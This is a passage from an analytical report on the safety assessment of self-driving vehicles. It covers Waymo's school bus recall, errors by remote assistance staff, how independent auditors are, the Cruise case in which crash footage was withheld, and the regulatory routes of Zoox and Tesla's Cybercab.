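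The 90% figure needs a basis, presumably the impact analysis, the repeated tests and the staged release. It also has to apply to each serious danger separately, because Waymo's August release could have predicted other drivers better on average and still been worse around school buses.

Better logs would let an assessor keep more of the old evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that tag each decision with the software version and the conditions, such as a dry city street by day. If an update changed how the software behaves in rain, for example, an assessor could set aside the decisions made in rain and keep the rest, provided the impact analysis was right.

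### Did the school bus repair work?

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October, based on a media report. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after updating all of them.

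The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing. "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended", the district wrote in a letter quoted by Government Technology.

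Violations continued after the repair. Cars passed school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB later began looking into another violation on 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the repair.

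The repair did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then includes most of a school year, so there could have been fewer incidents per week even if most came later. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing.

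Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that claim is complete, it would be decent evidence of a large improvement. The 12 citations linked to the original fault came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If cars, buses and enforcement stayed the same, about 18 school weeks without a citation would show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, and March to early November contains roughly that many. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. Waymo found the first violation it linked to the fault through its own monitoring, and that violation led to no citation.

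The incident of 12 January suggests that errors by remote staff may be another reason why violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

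The original fault was a wrong judgement about blocking the bus. In January the car stopped and asked for help, but the human gave the wrong answer. A test of the repaired software could therefore pass while cars still broke the same law for a different reason. An assessor should test both whether the old fault is gone and whether the cars wait for school buses.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, so Waymo may release many more versions before outsiders get a full explanation.

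### A recall with no repair

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already completed the update on 6 November, which means the cars have the new software but doesn't show that it works.

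The other recall, for the closed freeway lanes, came with no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways, as Rivers reports.

Waymo had done something similar in April, after an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used maps and weather controls that day to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood while it developed a final remedy. When a company files a recall without a remedy, NHTSA requires it to describe the remedy in an amended report.

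Restricting where cars drive is often a better emergency measure than a rushed software update, because an assessor can check the restriction against the map and it adds no new driving behaviour. But it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. A ban on all freeways is easy to verify, but keeping cars off roads that are about to flood depends on a forecast. Lifting a restriction is also a change, so it needs its own assessment.

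Phil and Junko's *Weekly News*, a newsletter Koopman co-writes, lists three problems (school buses, floods and construction zones) where a quick fix by Waymo led to further incidents and then a recall. The autumn freeway closures have since strengthened the newsletter's case. The list is selective, because a quick fix that worked would be unlikely to attract attention, but an auditor still has good reason to ask how Waymo decides a fix is ready.

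### New cities and new roads

At the time of the school bus recall, Waymo planned to enter Las Vegas, Detroit, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of its evidence would transfer to a new city much better than the rest. A reasonable assessor might sort it like this:

| Evidence from the old city | Value in the new city |
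|---|---|
| Brake tests and tests with broken sensors | Mostly holds, except on ice or unusually steep hills |
| Procedures for investigating near misses | Hold if the local operation has enough trained staff |
| Pedestrian detection rates | Hold in part, but need checking in local weather and light |
| Crash rates | Hold for similar streets and conditions |
| Tests of obedience to traffic law | Need checking against local law |
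| Maps and arrangements with emergency services | Need redoing |

Popov's method of weighting the accident rate in each condition by its share of miles can also adjust a crash rate for a new city. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 2 in heavy rain. In a city where 2% of miles are in heavy rain, its overall rate is 0.63. In a city with 10%, its rate would be 0.74, about 18% higher. This assumes that rain is equally dangerous in both cities, which may be wrong if one has worse drainage. The method also fails for conditions the fleet has rarely driven in, such as snow when it expands to Detroit.

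New roads in a familiar city raise the same problem. The flood fault affected faster roads, where the car might slow down for deep water but not stop. Tests on slow streets might not have revealed it.

The evidence may also have to apply to a different vehicle. In October 2026, Britain and its vehicle approval agency suggested to the UN group that authorities might approve a driving system separately from the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One assessment could then cover several models. But a van brakes differently from a small car and has its sensors in different places, so the proposal would still require validation in vehicles. Britain also warned that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

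### The people who help the car

Companies use "remote" for several kinds of human help. Another British paper for the UN group sorts them into four categories:

| Category | What the human does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated driving until someone lifts the block |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the automated system keeps driving |
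| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle from a distance |

In the January incident in Austin, the agent was providing remote assistance. Agents also help after a crash. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica that month, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Under the usual engineering definition, the automated system was driving in both cases, because the agent only gave advice. But in the January violation, the car stopped correctly for the school bus and then passed it because of the agent's bad advice. An auditor who examined only the software, because it counts as the driver, would miss part of the cause. NHTSA avoided this in its school bus investigation by asking about software, hardware, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle".

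An auditor therefore has to examine how often agents are wrong and what the car does with a wrong answer. If a fleet asks 10,000 questions a day and agents get one in 1,000 wrong, it receives ten wrong answers a day, most of them probably harmless. But a wrong "no" to the question in Austin could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car briefly. If the car's own cameras still detected an extended stop arm after a single "no", a sensible design would make the car wait or ask another agent.

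Staffing matters because cars tend to need help at the same time. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. Twenty agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is just enough. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and requests rise to 4,000 an hour, the queue grows by 2,800 an hour. After ten minutes, about 470 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than 20 minutes. That delay may be safe in a car park, but not in a freeway lane or in front of a fire station.

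A company can therefore affect the safety of its service without changing the software, by giving each agent more cars, moving the work to a new call centre or rewording a question. Each of these changes should get an impact analysis too. This will matter more as fleets grow. Claims Journal has linked to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. A software fix can also increase the need for people. Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that entered construction zones alongside its June software fix for those zones, according to its filing with NHTSA.

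Public evidence about remote assistance is limited. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies use remote operators. The NTSB's preliminary account of the January incident gives the agent's location, the question and the answer, but not the response time, what the agent could see or how many other cars the agent was helping. An auditor would need all three of those missing details to judge whether the mistake was a lapse or a predictable result of the working conditions. Waymo has had its remote assistance audited, but an audit of staffing and training also stops being valid when those change.

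Britain has suggested that the UN group consider rules for what a car must do when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive. An auditor could already test this by cutting the connection at awkward moments and checking whether the car stops somewhere safe.

### Monitoring under the UN rules

The new UN rules require manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences once their vehicles are on the road, according to Connected Automated Driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Britain told the UN group that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, and the European Commission asked for objective, measurable criteria. One criterion under discussion is the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. This would work for collisions, but not for a car that passes a school bus without touching anybody, because there is no crash to measure.

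The Commission also wants companies to track warning signs, such as near misses, before anyone gets hurt. It tested two simple indicators on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one normal drive, the better indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result for such a simple measure, but crashes are so rare that most of its alarms in real traffic would probably be false. It would also have missed the school bus violations, because the danger there was a child who might step out, not a vehicle ahead.

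Reports also have to arrive quickly to be useful. In the school bus case, Waymo decided on a software change 38 days after the first known violation, had updated every affected car after 56 days, and filed the recall after 79. If an authority had received only a yearly summary, Waymo could have repaired the fault before anyone outside the company examined either the fault or the repair.

In the Waymo cases, American authorities demanded documents, questioned whether a repair was adequate and, in California, barred the cars from freeways. An authority that grants type approval can in principle withdraw it, but that is a drastic response to a fault that the company may correct within weeks. The Commission has proposed an explicit process for moving from a reported problem to corrective action and a review of the approval, along with recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet. It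 also wants confidentiality rules for sharing the data, which will matter to countries that accept another country's approval, because they may need the incident reports to decide whether to keep accepting it.

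## How independent are the auditors, and what are they allowed to see?

An assessor who examines a repair or the cars' operation in a new city will sometimes find something that the company doesn't want to hear. The assessor needs access to the company's records to find such problems and enough independence to report them.

Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, defines reviewers as independent if they are technically able to do the review and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement. Competence is part of the definition because a reviewer who can't follow the argument has to take the developer's word for it. Koopman's example is a review board whose members know a lot about operations and system safety but little about machine learning. Engineers could easily give them an explanation that they wouldn't know enough to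 challenge.

In his example of a bad incentive, an assessor works for the head of engineering, who gets a large bonus if the car launches on time and threatens to fire the assessor for refusing to sign off. Few people would resist this pressure for long. It can also be subtler, as when an assessor owns stock options worth a few million dollars that a missed deadline would make worthless.

ISO 26262, the standard on faults, defines four levels of independence, I0 to I3, based on where the reviewer sits in the organisation. At I0 and I1, the reviewer only has to be a different person from the one who did the work. At I2 the reviewer must come from outside the team, and at I3 from outside the department. These rules address the problem of engineers checking their own work, but even an I3 reviewer can hold stock options in the company. Koopman points out that the rules also assume the company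 appoints competent reviewers and doesn't pressure them.

UL 4600 comes closer to his definition. Assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They can't have worked on the design, and their managers must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence, so a company can't simply declare one of its own employees independent.

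### Who picks the auditor?

An outside auditor can't be dismissed like an employee, but it may lose future work if the company dislikes its findings. The company can also hire several auditors and publish only a favourable result. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe car. If the company hires five such auditors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the car is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A public register that listed each audit before it started would expose this practice.

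Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. The lesson probably carries over to self-driving cars only in part, because honest assessors may disagree about a safety case, and a second team can't settle that by repeating a measurement.

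### An auditor who can't stop a launch

Even an independent assessor gives limited protection if the company can ignore the assessor's opinion. Koopman asks whether that opinion is in writing and whether a negative one blocks the release. A negative opinion might instead lead to a list of things to fix before launch, or be treated as advice that managers regularly overrule. He suggests that when a company cites an independent advisory board as proof of safety, journalists ask whether the board has an absolute veto.

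He also argues that a veto can help managers. If a company needs a positive assessment before launch, everyone under pressure to meet the launch date has a reason to fix the car so that it passes. That seems right as long as the assessor is hard to influence. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass is to find a more lenient assessor, so a veto does little good unless someone other than the company chooses the assessor.

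### What TÜV SÜD found at Waymo

In 2025 the German testing firm TÜV SÜD completed separate audits of Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance. It had already evaluated Waymo's work with emergency services. According to Waymo, the audits took several months. For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read the company's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. For remote assistance, it examined training and working practices and spent several days on site.

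TÜV SÜD concluded that the safety case programme followed all the guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium, on assessing safety cases, and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2. That standard sets out what an assurance case must contain and how its parts fit together, but not how good the evidence must be. TÜV SÜD also found that remote assistance followed AVSC's guidance on the subject.

TÜV SÜD's audit is decent evidence that Waymo has sound written procedures and that the staff interviewed use them. It is stronger evidence than Waymo's own word, because it would be difficult to fake consistent documents and interviews for several months. But TÜV SÜD audited the process for producing safety cases, and Waymo's announcement doesn't report that the auditors retested any claim about the car, such as how reliably it detects a closed lane. The announcement also lists no shortcomings and doesn't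 give the number of interviews, so a reader can't tell how thorough the audit was.

This evidence does not support the claim in Waymo's announcement that the audit verifies "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence". Waymo's procedures did not prevent the school bus fault of autumn 2025.

The remote assistance audit has similar limits. In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, a Waymo car drove on after a human agent gave it a wrong answer, although Waymo states that its cars don't rely solely on agents' answers. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, because even an excellent call centre makes some. To measure how often agents are wrong, an auditor would have to sample real questions and answers and check them against the video.

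### Einride, Gatik and Aurora

Einride, a Swedish company that makes driverless trucks without a cab, had the state-owned research institute RISE audit its safety case. Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* describes a broader review than Waymo's, covering the safety case, company procedures and governance. Einride set the scope to match the requirements of the Swedish transport regulator's trial scheme. RISE reported "satisfactory safety" for the truck's design and intended operating conditions, and the regulator received the result.

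That is a stronger conclusion than TÜV SÜD's, because it concerns the vehicle as well as the paperwork. The regulator's involvement also helps, because the regulator could refuse permission for a trial. But Einride promises everyone, including the general public, "impartial and verifiable assurance", and the public can't verify the conclusion without the findings behind it. Einride's summary contains praise and no specific weaknesses.

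Einride also looks forward to working with RISE on a "roadmap" to type approval. Koopman warns that an outside firm can either help a company prepare for an assessment or conduct the assessment itself, but loses its independence if it does both. RISE could avoid this problem by leaving the later assessment to someone else.

Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* reports that Gatik, an American self-driving truck developer that moves goods between sites such as warehouses, enlisted a third-party auditor to validate its safety case. Gatik presented this as more transparent than certifying itself, but the audit's value to outsiders depends on how much of the result they can see.

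Aurora promised not to launch driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until it had closed its safety case, meaning it had supported every claim in it. It reported the case was 99% complete at the end of January 2025, and began driverless runs that spring. Aurora explained its framework in a voluntary filing with NHTSA. Axios notes that such filings vary in rigour and that some read like marketing brochures.

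Promising to finish the safety case before launch is a useful discipline, but the percentage completed means little to an outsider. If a safety case has 1,000 claims, ten are still open when it is 99% complete, and one of them could be the claim that the truck detects a stopped vehicle at night.

Each of these companies decided whether to have a review and, if it used an outside auditor, which one. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an audit, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the industry.

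### Cruise and the missing footage

The Cruise case shows what can happen when officials depend on evidence the company presents. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver who first hit her fled.

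Cruise had video of the whole event. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to play the video without explaining it, and none of them told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. At three of the meetings, including the one with the California DMV, a bad internet connection interfered with the video, and Cruise's staff did not mention what the officials might have missed.

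The DMV said it saw footage only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. The penalties came the following year:

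| Authority | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | A penalty of $112,500 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | A penalty of $1.5 million and a consent order with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | A fine of $500,000 and an agreement to defer prosecution |

In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business.

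The fines come to about $2.1 million, which would hardly deter a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits cost the company far more. This supports Koopman's argument about vetoes, because the authority that could take the cars off the road had the most influence.

The footage that the DMV remembered seeing was misleading even though nobody had altered it. It showed the car braking for a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit, but left out the few seconds in which the car dragged the pedestrian, so the human driver seemed solely to blame. An authority can guard against this by setting the time window in advance, for example from 30 seconds before the first contact until the car has been parked for five minutes, and by having the data sent directly to its own computers.

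Quinn Emanuel's report also suggests that a paid investigator can be useful. Although Cruise chose the firm, the report criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The investigators had unusual access, including more than 200,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. But they were gentler than the prosecutors on the most damaging question, whether Cruise intended to mislead regulators. They found that the evidence did not establish such an intention. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

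The same weakness affects routine audits, where a company usually chooses which records to show. Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 hard-braking events, and a car behaved dangerously in 20 of them. If the company picks 50 for the auditor, it can leave out all 20. If the auditor picks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 64%, and if the auditor picks 150, it is about 96%. The auditor must also check that the list of 1,000 is complete.

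Companies can also report crashes late. In September 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain numerous crash reports that it had filed several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its reply confidential.

### Zoox asked for permission, and Tesla certified itself

In 2026 two companies took different legal routes to putting cars without a steering wheel or pedals on American roads. Zoox, which Amazon owns, applied for an exemption from the federal equipment standards. Tesla certified that its Cybercab already meets them. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal American system. The dispute is over whether a company can self-certify a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

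Zoox had first certified its vehicle itself, as Tesla did. NHTSA's *Certification* (2023) records that Zoox did so in June 2022 and that the agency opened an investigation the following March. In December 2024 an NHTSA inspection report listed several apparent violations of the standards, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). In August 2025 the agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration vehicles and closed the case. As a condition, NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards.

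Zoox then applied for permission to charge passengers, and NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on the application until 10 April. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), the agency granted the exemption in late July, the first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls. The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

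The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and brakes. NHTSA accepted that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which can expand as Zoox's driving system matures. These let the agency supervise the driving as well as the equipment, and do so in stages.

Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, with a small number of cars. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how far Tesla, in certifying the car, relied on deciding that some federal safety standards don't apply to it. The document that opened the investigation, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the certification covers 1,000 vehicles.

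A week later, NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. That maximum is about 66 times what Cruise paid in total. One request concerns a standard that requires a foot-operated brake control, though the Cybercab has no pedals. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, since a manufacturer may not disable legally required safety equipment.

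NHTSA maintains that its existing safety standards remain in force until it finishes changing them. Tesla may argue that rules for human drivers make no sense in a car that never has one. That argument is reasonable from an engineering standpoint, and NHTSA has itself proposed dropping the foot-control requirement for such cars. But self-certification would be a weak check if each manufacturer could decide which safety rules had become pointless.

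Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Tesla is avoiding an exemption because it would limit production, and Tesla's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. A limit like Zoox's, 2,500 cars a year, would have covered the first 1,000 Cybercabs, but building a million under it would take 400 years.

NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline by a month, to 30 October. Tesla answered, but the public version of its response consisted of one sentence, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). As of early November, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

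Neither route has yet given outsiders good evidence about how the cars drive. Whether the Cybercab meets the brake standard doesn't show how well it drives. Zoox's route does leave outsiders more to examine. NHTSA (2026) published a 14-page notice of its decision, and the public file includes the owner's manual, the emergency response guide and a public version of Zoox's answers to the agency's questions.

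### Should the public see the evidence?

NHTSA can read Tesla's reply, but the public cannot. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) in the late-reporting case cites NHTSA's own rules and the exemption in US freedom of information law for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In June 2025, Tesla also requested confidentiality for its answers about the safety of its Austin robotaxis, including how they perform in poor weather, according to the Reuters journalist Shepardson. That August, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) stated that another Tesla reply had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it.

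Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could copy years of work from detailed test results. Robotaxis film their passengers and everyone they pass, so releasing raw video would invade people's privacy. A list of unfixed weaknesses could help someone who wants to cause a crash.

These reasons justify keeping some of the evidence confidential much better than the rest. Anyone who sees a Cybercab in Austin can tell that it has no mirrors, so Tesla's legal explanation for leaving them out is unlikely to be a valuable trade secret, but the drawings and test data in the same file might be. Keeping the whole file confidential protects both, and prevents outsiders from checking whether NHTSA accepts a weak argument.

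Public access matters because regulators have incentives too. NHTSA says its policy is to support innovation and remove barriers as well as enforce the law. It opened the Cybercab investigation on the first day of service, which suggests that the industry has not captured it. Even so, people who share the road with these cars have a reasonable interest in checking NHTSA's work. The IIHS study of Waymo's crashes shows what outsiders can do with published data.

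A sensible compromise would give different people access to different evidence:

| Evidence | Best reason for secrecy | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven, crash counts and the auditor's main findings | Weak | Everyone |
| Video of a crash | Privacy | The authority and the auditor, and the public with faces and number plates hidden |
| A dangerous fault awaiting repair | Security | The authority and the auditor at once, and everyone after the repair |
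| Source code, network weights and detailed test data | Trade secrets | The auditor, on the company's premises |

The third row is the hardest to apply because people may need a warning before the repair is ready. If a car can't recognise closed freeway lanes, road workers' claim to know outweighs the company's claim to secrecy. The company can remove most of the conflict by keeping its cars off freeways until they are repaired.

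The company should also have to justify each redaction separately, since marking a whole file as confidential takes no effort. An authority could require a public summary of every answer and charge the company for the time officials spend rejecting unreasonable requests for secrecy.

### An audit scheme modelled on accounting

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, propose a general scheme for highly automated systems, including self-driving cars. It has three parts, which they call "AAA":

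- *Assessments* of risk take place before anyone uses the system. They cover everyone it might affect, including people who never chose to use it.
- *Audit trails* record what the system did and what was happening around it, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.
- *Adherence* means that the system follows the law wherever it operates. National boards for each industry would settle doubtful cases, with local branches where needed.

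The scheme is modeled on financial auditing. Investors generally trust company accounts because independent auditors check them against common rules. Under the scheme, auditors would turn laws and good practice into rules that a company either meets or doesn't. They would have access to confidential material so that it wouldn't have to be made public. Insurers could use the audit results to set prices.

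The audit trail is the most convincing part. In the Cruise case, a complete recording sent automatically to an authority would have shown the dragging even if staff hadn't mentioned it. Falco and colleagues also emphasise that people still have to collect witness statements and physical evidence and interpret them together with the recording.

One proposal is to put accident and near-miss data in a public collection, with the companies' names removed. The proposal notes that this goes further than aviation, where reporting individual incidents is voluntary and the public gets only approved analyses of the combined data. Anonymity would be difficult for robotaxis, though, because in a city with a single operator, readers could identify the company from the location alone. It might be simpler to name the companies and keep only the people involved anonymous.

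The comparison with accounting works less well for the pass/fail rules. Accountants can check whether a company has the cash it reports, but the new vehicle rules contain few thresholds, and much of a safety case depends on judgement. An auditor who needs yes-or-no questions tends to ask whether a hazard analysis exists, because that is easier to answer than whether the analysis is good. Falco and colleagues mention the fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an exception to the general trust in audited accounts. But Enron also paid its auditor large consulting fees, the sort of conflict that UL 4600 asks assessors to disclose.

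### Are there enough people to do the work?

Under the new rules, authorities will receive safety cases, simulation results, incident reports and continual software changes. The framework that Chen and colleagues built for Wayve's driving software contains at least 150 sub-cases. If two assessors each spend two days on every sub-case, which seems optimistic, the first assessment would take 600 working days, or nearly three years for one person. If a monthly update then affects a tenth of the sub-cases, checking the updates would take another 720 days a year. With five developers, the updates alone would occupy about 16 people full time, not counting work on new applicants or crash investigations.

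NHTSA's first investigation of Zoox suggests that even simple checks can be slow. The agency took 21 months to get from opening the case to an inspection report. The opening document listed a single vehicle, and NHTSA was checking whether its equipment met existing standards, which is much easier than assessing a safety case for learned software. The case is only weak evidence of a staff shortage, because waiting for the company's answers may account for some of the delay.

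In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up the first federal performance standards for automated driving. The money would pay for about eight specialists for the three years, at $200,000 a year each. NHTSA's partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which also runs AVSC, the group whose guidance TÜV SÜD used at Waymo. It makes sense to involve industry engineers, who know the technology best, but NHTSA will need enough experts of its own to recognise a standard that is too easy to meet.

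Authorities can hire outside reviewers, as California is now allowed to do. This adds capacity but brings back the incentive problem, because the few firms with the right skills also want work from developers. One solution is for the authority to charge developers a fee, use it to pay a reviewer the authority chooses, and have a second team repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat. The authority would still need staff who can tell a good review from a bad one.

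Recruiting independent auditors will be difficult. Many of the people who understand this software well enough have worked for the companies that build it, and some still own shares. An authority that rejected all of them might end up with auditors who have no conflicts of interest but can't follow the safety argument.
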